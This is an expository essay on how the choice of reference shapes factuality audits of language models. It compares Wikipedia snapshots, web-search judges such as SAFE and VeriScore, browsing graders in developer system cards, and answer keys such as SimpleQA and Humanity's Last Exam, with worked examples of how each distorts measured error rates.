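If Wikipedia were audited like a language model, with its cited sources as the reference standard, the strict rule would give it a falsehood rate of more than a quarter. That rate is not a credible estimate of how much of Wikipedia is false. Leads often give dates and places of birth that the body does not repeat, and the team could check only sources that are free to read online, which excluded the printed books and paywalled articles behind many biographies. The judgements are also uncertain. In a pilot on 160 claims, agreement among the human annotators was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although GPT-4o-mini did about as well as they did. The study leaves open how much of Wikipedia is false, but an auditor who doubts a sentence there will often be unable to resolve the doubt by following its citation.

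Contradictions are better evidence of error, because two conflicting statements cannot both be true. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in the 1 November 2024 version of English Wikipedia. They drew 700 facts at random and checked each with CLAIRE, a program that uses a language model to search the rest of Wikipedia for conflicting passages. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and human reviewers confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3 percent of the sample (99 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 5.0 percent). The team treats 3.3 percent as a minimum because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

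Many contradictions are small. Of the 331 in a larger collection that the team confirmed, 55 percent were between numbers, and 23 percent were between numbers that differed by only one. Others are more serious. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer says his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34 for most of that year.

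A checker who stops at the first relevant passage will not notice the problem. A model that gives Costa's age as 29 is right according to one article and wrong according to the other. Semnani and colleagues found the same problem in FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER, where 7.3 percent of the claims that annotators had labelled as supported conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. FActScore's automatic version mostly avoids such conflicts by searching only the subject's own page, but it therefore misses facts like Arbore's job. An auditor who names "Wikipedia" as the reference should say which pages the judge may use and which page takes precedence when two conflict.

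The 3.3 percent figure measures contradictions, and Wikipedia's error rate could be lower, since one statement in a conflicting pair may well be correct. The error rate could also be higher, because the figure leaves out mistakes that contradict nothing, either because they appear in only one place or because every article repeats them.

### What it takes to get into Wikipedia

An auditor who treats a claim as true because it appears in Wikipedia is relying on a test that Wikipedia's editors do not apply. Under the site's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, editors may add information only if a reliable source has already published it, however sure they are that it is true. An older version was blunter: "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth." MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* quotes that line and concludes that objective truth isn't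 all that important on Wikipedia. This seems a little unfair, since the policy insists on reliable sources because they are usually right, and an anonymous volunteer has few other ways to show that something is true. But the rule does let in some false claims and keep out some true ones.

Suppose Wikipedia had an article on the closure of Helen Marsh's town library. An editor could cite the newspaper for the false claim that she voted against it. The former clerk could not correct the article from memory and would need a published source, although minutes in a publicly accessible archive would count. Real experts have had similar trouble. In 2012 the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse complained about the treatment of his contributions to the article on the Haymarket affair of 1886.

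Absence from Wikipedia is even weaker evidence. Editors may leave out a well-sourced fact if they agree that it does not improve the article. They are supposed to remove contentious claims about living people immediately if the sourcing is poor, and a subject that no reliable, independent source has covered should have no article. A model that makes a true but thinly documented accusation against a living person will therefore usually fail under the strict rule. A cautious developer may be happy with that outcome, but it results from Wikipedia's policy of protecting people's reputations, not from a finding that the accusation is false. The gaps are not limited to accusations, since Wikipedia supports only two fifths of the biographical claims that Amatya and colleagues could support from the web.

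When reliable sources disagree, the policy directs editors to present the various positions and attribute each to whoever holds it. A sentence such as "John Smith argues X" then supports only the claim that Smith argues X, but a hurried judge may take it as support for X.

The policy also forbids editors from citing Wikipedia itself, because its content comes from users. They have to find the sources behind an article, confirm that these support the material, and cite them directly. An auditor could sensibly do the same for the claims that matter most.

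### Frozen copies and live pages

Wikipedia changes constantly, so naming it as the reference does not identify a specific text. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) tracked 107 articles, on subjects from the speed of light to Bitcoin, through their revision histories. Later revisions replaced 68.2 percent of the 11,157 facts it extracted, and the median lifetime of a fact was 99 days. The study counted opening sentences and section summaries as facts, so many of the replacements were presumably rewordings. Its selection, which includes COVID-19 and ChatGPT, is also not typical of Wikipedia. Still, an auditor who checks claims against the live pages in January and again in June is using two different references.

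Using a frozen copy of Wikipedia makes a check repeatable. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as it stood on 1 April 2023, so anyone with the same copy can repeat their check against the same evidence. But the copy becomes outdated as the world changes and newer models are released.

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the world's most populous country. One set of test questions, released in May 2023, accepts China as the answer. The answer is now India, which overtook China in April 2023 by the United Nations' estimate. A copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023 is probably out of date on this point too. If so, checking a model's claim against either source today would mark "China" correct and "India" incorrect.

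| Claim | Frozen copy of 1 April 2023 | Live page |
|---|---|---|
| "India is the most populous country." | Contradicted | Supported |
| "China is the most populous country." | Supported | Contradicted |

Jiang and colleagues measured how many accepted answers had gone out of date in five widely used question sets released between 2017 and 2023. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, searched for the current answers in July 2025, and found that 24 to 64 percent of the accepted answers to those questions were outdated. Such questions made up only 2 to 20 percent of each set, so the outdated answers amount to just under 1 percent of all questions in the least affected set and about 9 percent in the most affected. These figures are approximate because the search was automatic, and people who reviewed a sample of its answers found about a tenth of them wrong.

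An outdated answer key lowers the scores of better-informed models more. GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that the old key marked wrong on 17 to 24 percent of the changeable questions, depending on the set. The older and smaller Llama 2 did so on 9 to 15 percent. An ageing reference can therefore hide part of the improvement from one model to the next.

Live pages don't have this problem, but anybody can edit them between two audits. The model's score can then change even if its answers stay the same, whether an editor corrects a mistake, a vandal adds one, or a developer's employee changes an article to match what the model says. Recording which revision of each page the judge used removes much of the difficulty, because Wikipedia keeps old revisions and a second auditor can normally retrieve the same text and see what has changed since.

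Keeping old facts alongside new ones also helps a checker distinguish a claim that used to be true from one that never was. *HoH* (2025), a test of how outdated information affects language models, compares successive copies of Wikipedia to find sentences in which a fact has changed, and stores the outdated answer next to the current one. Whoever writes the scoring rule must also decide whether an outdated claim counts as false. It should if the user asked who runs a company today, but perhaps not if the model made clear that its information dated from 2023.

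### When the reference is also the training text

Developers routinely train language models on Wikipedia, which gives the models an advantage when a checker uses Wikipedia as the reference. *It's All Training* (2026) allows an unusually clean test of this effect because its models learned from artificial text based mainly on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The team asked its largest model about the subjects of 500 of those articles and checked its claims against the articles. They then repeated the test with 600 well-reviewed Wikipedia articles that were not used in training. For comparison, they also tested OLMoE, a model of similar working size trained on text from the web.

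| | Trained on the Wikipedia set | Trained on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on subjects in the set | 82% | 83% |
| Precision on other subjects | 62% | 81% |
| Refusals on other subjects | 67% | 7% |

Precision here is the share of claims the article supports, out of those it supports or contradicts. The two models look equally reliable on subjects in the set, but the first is much less accurate on the others, even though it declines to answer about two thirds of them.

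The scoring rule also affects the comparison. When claims that the article doesn't settle count against the model, the Wikipedia-trained model scores 46 percent on subjects in the set and OLMoE scores 33 percent. Their precision was almost the same, so the difference comes from the share of claims that the article doesn't settle, which was 44 percent for the Wikipedia-trained model and 60 percent for OLMoE. A model trained on the reference also learns which facts appear in it, and this raises its score under the strict rule.

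A model that has memorised accurate Wikipedia articles can legitimately score well by reproducing their facts, but its score is a poor guide to how it will do on other subjects. Scores for human writing need the same caution. Min and colleagues found that human-written biographies scored higher than those of any model, but they took the human ones from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, so they were largely scoring Wikipedia against itself.

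One remedy is to use articles that did not exist when the model was trained. For *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 articles that editors had created between March and December 2025 and that had passed Wikipedia's quality review. They saved the pages on 15 December and plan to keep updating the set. This helps only in part, since a new article may cover an old subject. One of the 100 is about parasitic ants, and much of its content was presumably on the web long before the article was written.

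Wang and colleagues used these articles to test research agents, which are programs that search the web and write long reports with citations. Depending on the system, 8 to 25 percent of an agent's statements conflicted with the Wikipedia article, but only 3 to 7 percent conflicted with the pages the agent had cited. Some systems cite few of their statements, so the two figures may not cover the same statements. Wang and colleagues count both kinds of conflict as explicit falsehoods. Counting a conflict with Wikipedia this way assumes that the article is right and the agent's source is wrong, which is likely for a carefully reviewed article but not certain.

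New articles also don't fix the mistakes a model has learned from old ones. If it learned the wrong age for Costa from the article on Niemeyer, a checker who consults that article will confirm the error. Suppose Wikipedia is wrong on 2 of every 100 points a test covers. A model that always gave the true answer would score 98 percent, while one that had memorised Wikipedia, mistakes included, would score 100 percent.

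## Search results as the reference

A checker can search the web instead of relying on one encyclopaedia. The web covers far more than Wikipedia, including recent events and the local newspapers and company announcements that Wikipedia's editors leave out. Search results also give a judge model evidence beyond its own memory. In *SAGE* (2025), a study of search-based judging, GPT-3.5 marked 81 percent of its own answers to one set of questions as correct without evidence. With search results, it marked 64 percent as correct, close to its score of 63 percent against the accepted answers. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but any judge that relies on memory alone is likely to repeat the mistakes of a model with similar training.

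The web has no edition or version number, so an auditor who names "Google Search" as the reference tells readers very little about which pages the judge will see.

### How SAFE works

The best-known checker of this kind is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) later described its steps in detail and criticised them.

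1. *Split.* A language model splits the answer into claims, using instructions taken almost unchanged from FActScore.
2. *Make self-contained.* The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "His notable film credits include The Game" is useless as a search until somebody replaces "his" with the name of the actor, Lanny Flaherty. FActScore can do without this step because it checks every claim against the subject's own article.
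3. *Filter for relevance.* The model drops claims that have nothing to do with the question, such as a remark about the Nile in an answer about the Eiffel Tower.
4. *Search.* The model writes a Google query for the claim and collects the results. It does this five times by default.
5. *Judge.* The model decides whether the results support the claim.

The Decoder reported that SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human annotators. Zhao and colleagues later put the cost at $0.49 and found that SAFE took 28 minutes per answer when it handled the claims one at a time.

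### What the disputed cases show

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on 16,011 biography claims that Min and colleagues' annotators had already labelled for FActScore. SAFE gave the same label as the annotators for 72 percent of them. Wei's team then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged that SAFE was right in 76, the annotators in 19, and neither in 5.

The paper called this kind of performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that the term might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, and compared its use here to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat, which reported the exchange, agreed that SAFE would have to compete with expert fact-checkers to justify the term.

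Min and colleagues' annotators also had to work from preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the whole web, as Zhao and colleagues note. Even a better-paid annotator who correctly marked a claim as unsupported by those pages would be counted wrong, and SAFE right, if a recheck found support for the claim on the web.

How much of the gap this explains is uncertain, but Zhao and colleagues provide a useful comparison. They had three people with full internet access label 786 claims from biographies. They took the majority verdict as correct and measured how often each automatic method agreed with it. Their own method, BAFE, checks a claim against a Wikipedia page and runs one Google search if the page does not support it.

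| Method | Reference | Agreement with people who had the web | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | 70.0% | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Google | 84.5% | 28.7 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then Google | 89.3% | 7.2 |

SAFE, which used the web, disagreed with annotators limited to Wikipedia on 28 percent of claims. FActScore, which was limited to Wikipedia, disagreed with people who could use the web on 30 percent. When both the program and the people could use the web, they disagreed on about 16 percent. These figures are not strictly comparable because the claims came from different biographies, but they suggest that much of the apparent human error in the original test came from checking claims against different references.

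The comparison on disputed cases also left out the 72 percent of claims on which SAFE and the annotators agreed. This is discrepant resolution, a practice the FDA warns against.

Human labels contain many errors. *DeepFact* (2026) compared an automatic verifier with the existing labels for 200 claims in the ExpertQA dataset and found 90 disagreements. Fourteen involved sentences that arguably should not have been labelled at all, such as generic advice. *DeepFact* gave a sample of 30 of the others to experts to relabel blind, and the experts sided with the verifier on 28. The experts could use search engines and language models, which may have led them to the same evidence as the verifier, but that can't fully explain such a lopsided result.

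### What VeriScore changes

Song and colleagues built VeriScore because they thought SAFE checked too many claims that were not worth checking. For example, SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number". It would also turn a sentence about a museum into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A single mistake in such a sentence can be counted several times.

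VeriScore extracts only *verifiable* claims, each of which describes one event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as the time and place. It ignores advice, opinion and fiction. The extraction model receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Three people who compared lists of claims from the two methods preferred VeriScore's 93 percent of the time.

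VeriScore also leaves out SAFE's relevance filter. Song and colleagues had tried the filter on 211 claims and found that it removed 11 percent of them, and that more than half of the removed claims were relevant. One of these relevant claims gave the construction date of a castle, in an answer to a question about what castles looked like inside.

VeriScore searches Google for the claim itself and keeps the title, link and snippet (a short extract) of up to ten results as evidence. The judge can label a claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive, but Song and colleagues merge the last two because search results rarely contradict a claim outright. VeriScore therefore applies the strict rule with these snippets as the reference, so a claim counts as correct only if they support it.

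The final score is not a falsehood rate, however. If an answer contains C claims and S of them are supported, then

precision P = S / C

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

score = 2PR / (P + R),

where K is the median number of claims that all the tested models make in answers of that type. For biographies K was 26. A model that makes 10 claims, all supported, has perfect precision but scores only 56 out of 100, because it has said too little. A model that makes 40 claims, 26 of them supported, scores 79, even though more than a third of its claims lack support. This is a reasonable way to reward useful answers, but an auditor who wants a falsehood rate should take 1 − P and leave the rest.

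VeriScore is still used in recent work. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which proposes a way to make long answers more accurate, uses it as the main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge. But a better judge cannot make up for what the snippets leave out. One claim that failed was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No snippet mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. A historian might have settled the matter by combining several sources, but Song and colleagues concede that reasoning over snippets often cannot establish whether such an unsupported claim is a hallucination. For this reason, FaStFact, a later checker described in *ElementCheck* (2026), reads longer passages from the pages.

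### How developers use browsing judges

SAFE and VeriScore follow a fixed sequence of searches. In a newer approach, the judge has a browser and selects what to look up and which pages to open. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes two tests of this type.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the card, shows results from a test in which a language model with web access checked answers for major and minor errors. The prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models being tested could also browse the web.

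| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

People who independently assessed claims agreed with the judge 75 percent of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and reported that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did. This result resembles the one for SAFE and has the same weakness.

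The 75 percent agreement is also hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. If the claims that people checked were typical of these answers, and everyone marked each claim either right or wrong, the judge would have marked at most about 13 percent wrong. To reach 25 percent disagreement, people would have had to mark all of those right and another 12 percent wrong that the judge had marked right. The sample more probably contained an unusual number of doubtful claims. In either case, nobody can calculate a margin of error for the 4.5 percent from the agreement figure.

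In the second test, OpenAI's o3 listed the claims in answers to prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, the question set that Wei and colleagues published with SAFE. It then checked the claims in batches of ten with its browsing tool and marked each as true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the models could browse while answering. Because o3 graded both its own answers and those of gpt-5-thinking, any bias towards its own answers would have narrowed that gap.

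OpenAI still used browsing judges in 2026 but disclosed less about them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, again describes a "grading model with web access". The evaluation used three sets of deliberately difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had reported an error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, and the section on hallucinations does not report how often the grader agreed with people.

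A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results only for conversations in which users had flagged an error. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The section does not specify what evidence was used to identify errors for either measure. Unless someone checked the flagged errors, the second measure also depends on the users having been right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, lists the same kind of test under hallucinations.

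Other developers rely more on answer keys. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported scores on fixed question sets such as SimpleQA Verified, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the model's card.

### Date, place and wording

A search engine can return different pages for the same query next month or in another country, so researchers who study search take precautions. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared ten models that search the web and sent all their queries within the same 15 days. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran every Google query as if from one town in Illinois. These precautions don't show how much the results would otherwise vary.

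Huang and colleagues cite two studies that give more direct evidence on wording. Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 55,393 popular queries and found that phrasing strongly affected whether Google showed an AI-written summary. Jang and colleagues (2026) reworded questions without changing the meaning and found that, in systems that decide when to look something up, the rewording changed both those decisions and the quality of the answers.

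The wording of a search query can determine a fact-checker's verdict, because a query that repeats a false claim tends to bring up pages that make the same claim. If the judge searches for "Helen Marsh voted against closing the town library", as VeriScore would, it will probably find the newspaper report that says so. A search for the council's minutes from 2019 might find the record that she abstained.

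The usual remedy is to save the queries, the date, the location, the results and the text of each page the judge opened, so that a second auditor can examine the same evidence. Saving the pages later doesn't work nearly as well. Seo and colleagues tried to download every page that their ten models had cited, but obtained only 58.3 percent of the 396,670 addresses. The failures were concentrated among forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated visitors, so the pages they did obtain were a biased sample.

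Even a complete record of search results covers only the claims that somebody searched for. A new model will make different claims, so the auditor must search again, and some of the difference between the old and new models' scores may come from changes in the search engine's results. A frozen copy of Wikipedia avoids this problem because the auditor can use the same copy to check both models.

### One web, several search systems

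Huang and colleagues ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems and compared the 100 sites that each system cited most often. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared sites by the number that appear on either list, so an overlap of 25 percent means that about 40 of the 100 sites were on both. An OpenAI model with web search overlapped 25 percent with ordinary Google results and 24 percent with Google's AI summaries. The two Google products overlapped 68 percent with each other.

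The systems also drew on different kinds of site. Social media and forums made up 13.4 percent of ordinary Google results but only 0.1 percent of the OpenAI model's citations. Encyclopaedias and other reference works made up 27.3 percent of the OpenAI model's citations and about 10 percent of Google's. All of the systems cited Wikipedia more than any other site, and it appeared in the ordinary Google results for 81 percent of these queries. Checkers who search the web to avoid Wikipedia's errors will therefore often still rely on it.

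These studies examined systems that answer questions, and a judge might search differently. But a judge still has to get its pages from some search system, and the choice seems to matter a good deal. Seo and colleagues attribute 88 to 96 percent of the variation in citation quality to differences between providers. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, found that a simpler DeepSeek model with a good search tool did better than a DeepSeek reasoning model with a worse one. An auditor who names the judge model but not its search tool may be omitting the more important of the two.

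Running several searches on one engine adds little. Zhao and colleagues saw many duplicates among SAFE's five searches per claim, and suspected that the extra results sometimes distracted the judge. Their own method did better with one search, although it also had the advantage of starting with Wikipedia. Using different engines should bring in more new pages. The auditor then needs a rule for conflicting results and a way to recognise when several news sites carry the same agency report, so that they count as one source.

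### Support from poor sources

If a judge accepts any page that backs a claim, it can mark a false claim as true because one unreliable page supports it. Seo and colleagues studied what search-equipped models cite, using 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. Of 761,495 citations, 29.2 percent were to blogs and social media, 21.1 percent to companies' own pages, 17.5 percent to official institutions and 8.8 percent to research.

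The study rated each source by whether its type suited the subject, so a personal blog might be acceptable for a question about cooking but not for one about medicine. It found that 27.1 percent of citations were to unsuitable sources. Some of those pages may still have been accurate, because the ratings depend on the kind of publication and even a careful doctor's blog would fail. The team also chose communities where companies have a reason to influence opinion, so the share would probably be lower for a subject like biographies of dead politicians.

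In addition, 30.6 percent of the citations misrepresented the page they pointed to. Models that chose more suitable sources did not always report them more accurately. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0 percent of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3 percent of the time, whereas a Claude Haiku model had rates of 30.1 and 12.3 percent. If judges behave similarly, picking one because it chooses good sources might reduce reference error but increase judge error.

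Jin and colleagues used a language model to score 3,996 source pages from twelve systems on eight qualities, including accuracy, neutrality and how recently the page was updated. They first calibrated the model on 45 pages that two graduate students had graded by hand. On neutrality, GPT-5's sources averaged 4.55 out of 5 and those of Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.62. The accuracy scores pose a problem, because rating the accuracy of a reference requires comparing it with another reference.

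People can also publish pages to influence the result. A company could post the same flattering claim on ten sites, or a government could post a convenient lie on as many, and a judge that treats each page as separate evidence would find the claim well supported. Language models make such pages very easy to produce. Some pages may contain old answers from the model under test.

A list of accepted domains solves much of this problem, but it also causes more true claims to fail. In an invented example, a model makes 100 claims, of which 10 are false. A judge searching the open web finds support for 85 of the 90 true claims and 4 of the false ones, so the strict rule gives a falsehood rate of 11 percent. When the auditor restricts the judge to official institutions, universities and a few large newspapers, it finds support for only 70 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. The rate rises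 to 29 percent because 3 more false claims and 15 more true ones now fail.

Limiting the search to listed sources does the most harm to checks on local and specialised subjects. The newspaper in Marsh's town would probably not be on the list. Leaving it out would prevent an error in this case, but would also exclude everything the paper had correctly reported about the council. Seo and colleagues' example of the cooking blog suggests that a single list for all subjects is also too crude. An auditor can draw up a separate list for each subject, but somebody then has to decide which subject each claim belongs to.

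### When the model and the judge read the same pages

Most chatbots now search the web before they answer. If the judge searches too, it may find the page that the model copied and mark the claim as supported. The check then measures faithfulness, meaning whether the model copied the page correctly, but the auditor reports it as factuality.

Suppose two models each make 100 claims, 6 of them false. The first model took its 6 false claims from web pages, and the judge finds the pages behind 4 of them, so it marks those 4 as true. The second model wrote from memory and invented its 6, so the judge finds support for none of them. If the judge makes no other mistakes, the first model's measured falsehood rate is 2 percent and the second's is 6 percent. A developer could therefore lower the measured rate by giving a model a search tool, even if the number of false claims stayed the same.

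Searching usually prevents errors, so an improvement after adding a search tool is not evidence that the check is circular. OpenAI's GPT-5 card helpfully reports results with and without browsing. Without browsing, the model cannot copy a page it has just found, though it may have learned from the same page in training.

To reduce the problem, the auditor can record every page the model opened and hide those pages from the judge, along with any copies on other sites. Exact copies are easy to detect, but a rewritten version of the same press release is harder to catch, and an article that draws on the original page without citing it may be impossible to identify. Giving the judge a different search engine from the model's should also help, because the results of different search engines overlap fairly little.

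Blocking can remove good evidence as well as bad. If a model takes an unemployment figure from the national statistics office, the office's page is the best source, and most other pages with the figure copied it from there. If all these pages were blocked, the judge would find nothing, and the strict rule would count a correct and well-sourced claim as false. A better rule might be to let the judge consult primary sources, whether or not the model had used them, and to block the rest. The auditor would then also need a list of primary sources.

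### How much of the open web is left

An auditor who adopts all of these remedies has specified the accepted domains, the search engine, the date and place, how to write queries and which pages to hide. This is close to choosing a corpus. The list of domains makes most of the difference, because it determines in advance which pages can support a claim. An auditor who saves the results without such a list is still relying on the search company's selection of pages.

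The corpus behind a search engine is much larger than Wikipedia, which is the main reason to prefer it. But the judge sees only the engine's few top-ranked pages, and the engine's operator can change the ranking at any time without telling the auditor. If someone suspects that the judge missed something, they can search a frozen copy of Wikipedia again in full. They can't do this with saved search results, which leave out the lower-ranked pages.

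The auditor could remove that dependence by downloading the accepted sites and searching them with unchanging software. The saved copy would be a chosen corpus in the full sense, open to inspection and reusable for the next model, but it would start to go out of date immediately. It would suit certificates for questions about history or chemistry. For questions about last week's news, the judge has to use live search, and the auditor can certify only the rate against the pages saved at the time.

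## Answer keys and expert judgement as the reference

The references so far are all texts written for another purpose. An auditor can instead ask people to decide what is true. People can write an answer key, a fixed list of questions with one accepted answer each. Specialists can write a rubric listing the points a good answer should include or avoid. Professional fact-checkers can read what the model wrote and give a verdict. People sometimes know things that a judge couldn't learn from any available document, as the former council clerk did in the library example. But they usually consult documents too, and they don't always agree.

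### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

The best-known answer key for language models is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. (This is a different Wei from the one behind SAFE.) Human annotators wrote its 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

1. One annotator writes a question with a single answer that won't change over time, and links to a page that supports it. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" is not allowed, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right. The annotator has to ask which city or which company.
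2. The same annotator reads four answers from OpenAI models and keeps the question only if at least one is wrong.
3. A second annotator answers the question without seeing the first answer. The question survives only if the two answers match and the annotators' sources come from at least two websites.

The team thus settled disagreements by deleting the question. To estimate how many errors were left, it had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the remaining questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. The team found that the grader had erred on 15 of them, and that the third annotator had given an incomplete answer or misread a source on 13. The other 28 were due to real faults in the key, such as ambiguous questions and reputable sources that contradict each other. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval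 Reserve. The team estimated the key's error rate at about 3 percent.

That is probably an underestimate. If all three annotators find the same incorrect web page, they will agree and the check will miss the error. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with a second website supporting the answer. Google's closed-book FACTS test relies on Wikipedia even more, since Cheng and colleagues required it to support every answer.

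### What SimpleQA Verified removed and corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), a team at Google, cut the SimpleQA list to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed most of the others for reasons other than errors. They dropped 1,231 because another question used the same source page, and 1,068 more because they were too similar to others or overrepresented a topic or type of answer. The original list had 119 questions about the founding of Colombian towns, for example. They dropped another 809 because their sources were on sites that restrict how AI companies use their content. This changed what the answer key covers, since an obscure fact may appear on only a few sites.

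The team looked for conflicting sources only after that, using several models with web search. It removed questions that were ambiguous or had more than one defensible answer, and corrected answers and links where it could. It also removed numerical questions if the sources differed from the accepted answer by more than 5 percent. Finally, it replaced many exact numbers with ranges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score changed as follows.

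| State of the key | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search for conflicting sources | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After removing or correcting other conflicting answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After removing conflicting numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After adding accepted ranges | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After removing some of the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The model's score rose by more than four points although the model had not changed. Nearly two of those points came from the ranges alone, on the same 1,073 questions. The score then fell because the team wanted to keep the test difficult.

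The ranges also show that somebody has to decide how wrong an answer must be before it counts as false. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The accepted answer is 2,111,578, but the key allows anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A model that answers 2,111,532 has stated a false number within the range. Most people would overlook the error, but an accountant who needs the exact figure might not.

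The search for conflicts removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12 percent, which is four times the error rate OpenAI had estimated. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a difference between sources doesn't prove that the key is wrong. But Haas and colleagues had also favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and these are very likely to include questions whose accepted answer is wrong.

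### What a score on a key measures

A grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score is not a falsehood rate. It combines two quantities,

A = (correct answers) ÷ (all questions)

B = (correct answers) ÷ (questions attempted)

score = 2AB / (A + B).

On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o attempted 97 percent of the questions and answered 34.4 percent of all the questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5 percent and answered 19.2 percent correctly. GPT-4o therefore gave about 63 wrong answers per 100 questions and Claude Opus 4 about 16, but GPT-4o had the higher score, 34.9 to 28.3. Both models are now old, but the formula would treat newer ones the same way. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can reward guessing, and suggest an alternative that deducts p points for each wrong answer. With p = 9, guessing raises the expected score only if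 the model is more than 90 percent sure. An auditor who wants a falsehood rate can report 1 − B, along with the share of questions attempted.

These scores measure how accurately a model answers from memory, so they don't apply to products with a search tool. With search, models answer nearly every question on SimpleQA Verified correctly, according to Haas and colleagues.

Answer-key scores also don't describe long answers very well. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, put the same factual questions to 16 models, both alone and as part of longer requests. A model may give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for nothing else, then get it wrong in an account of his life. The mismatch between short and long answers was systematic, and a run of wrong answers tended to lead to more.

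An answer key can check only claims that fit a short question with one lasting answer, so it couldn't settle whether a biography describes somebody's career fairly. It would probably also leave out Helen Marsh's vote on the library, because only the newspaper's website reports it and SimpleQA's rules require two websites. If a second site had copied the newspaper's mistake, the question could have passed every check with the wrong answer.

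### When specialists write the key

Ordinary annotators can look up an award winner but cannot settle a question in organic chemistry. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in many fields. They included only questions that the best models of the time could not answer.

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. An agent called Crow compared each official answer with published research, and independent specialists also took part in the review. The literature directly contradicted 29 percent of the answers (± 3.7 points), supported about 50 percent, and left about 20 percent open to interpretation.

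One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the accepted answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and theory predicts that a larger amount would be solid. The answer is defensible if "noble gas" means a column of the periodic table, but a knowledgeable chemist could give a different one.

Part of the explanation is that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The rule that models had to fail a question for it to be kept also raised the share of faulty questions. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong accepted answer. If models answer 80 percent of the 950 sound questions correctly, 190 of those are kept. If no model gives any of the wrong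 accepted answers, all 50 faulty questions are kept too, and their share rises from 5 percent to 21 percent. With models that answer 95 percent of the sound questions correctly, it would rise to just over half. Better models therefore make this way of choosing questions less reliable, unless somebody carefully checks the questions that are kept.

The exam's makers responded with their own review, in which several experts examined each question in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. They reported that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18 percent of these questions. Counting every question that at least one expert disputed would have raised the figure to 25 percent, which the makers note is close to FutureHouse's result.

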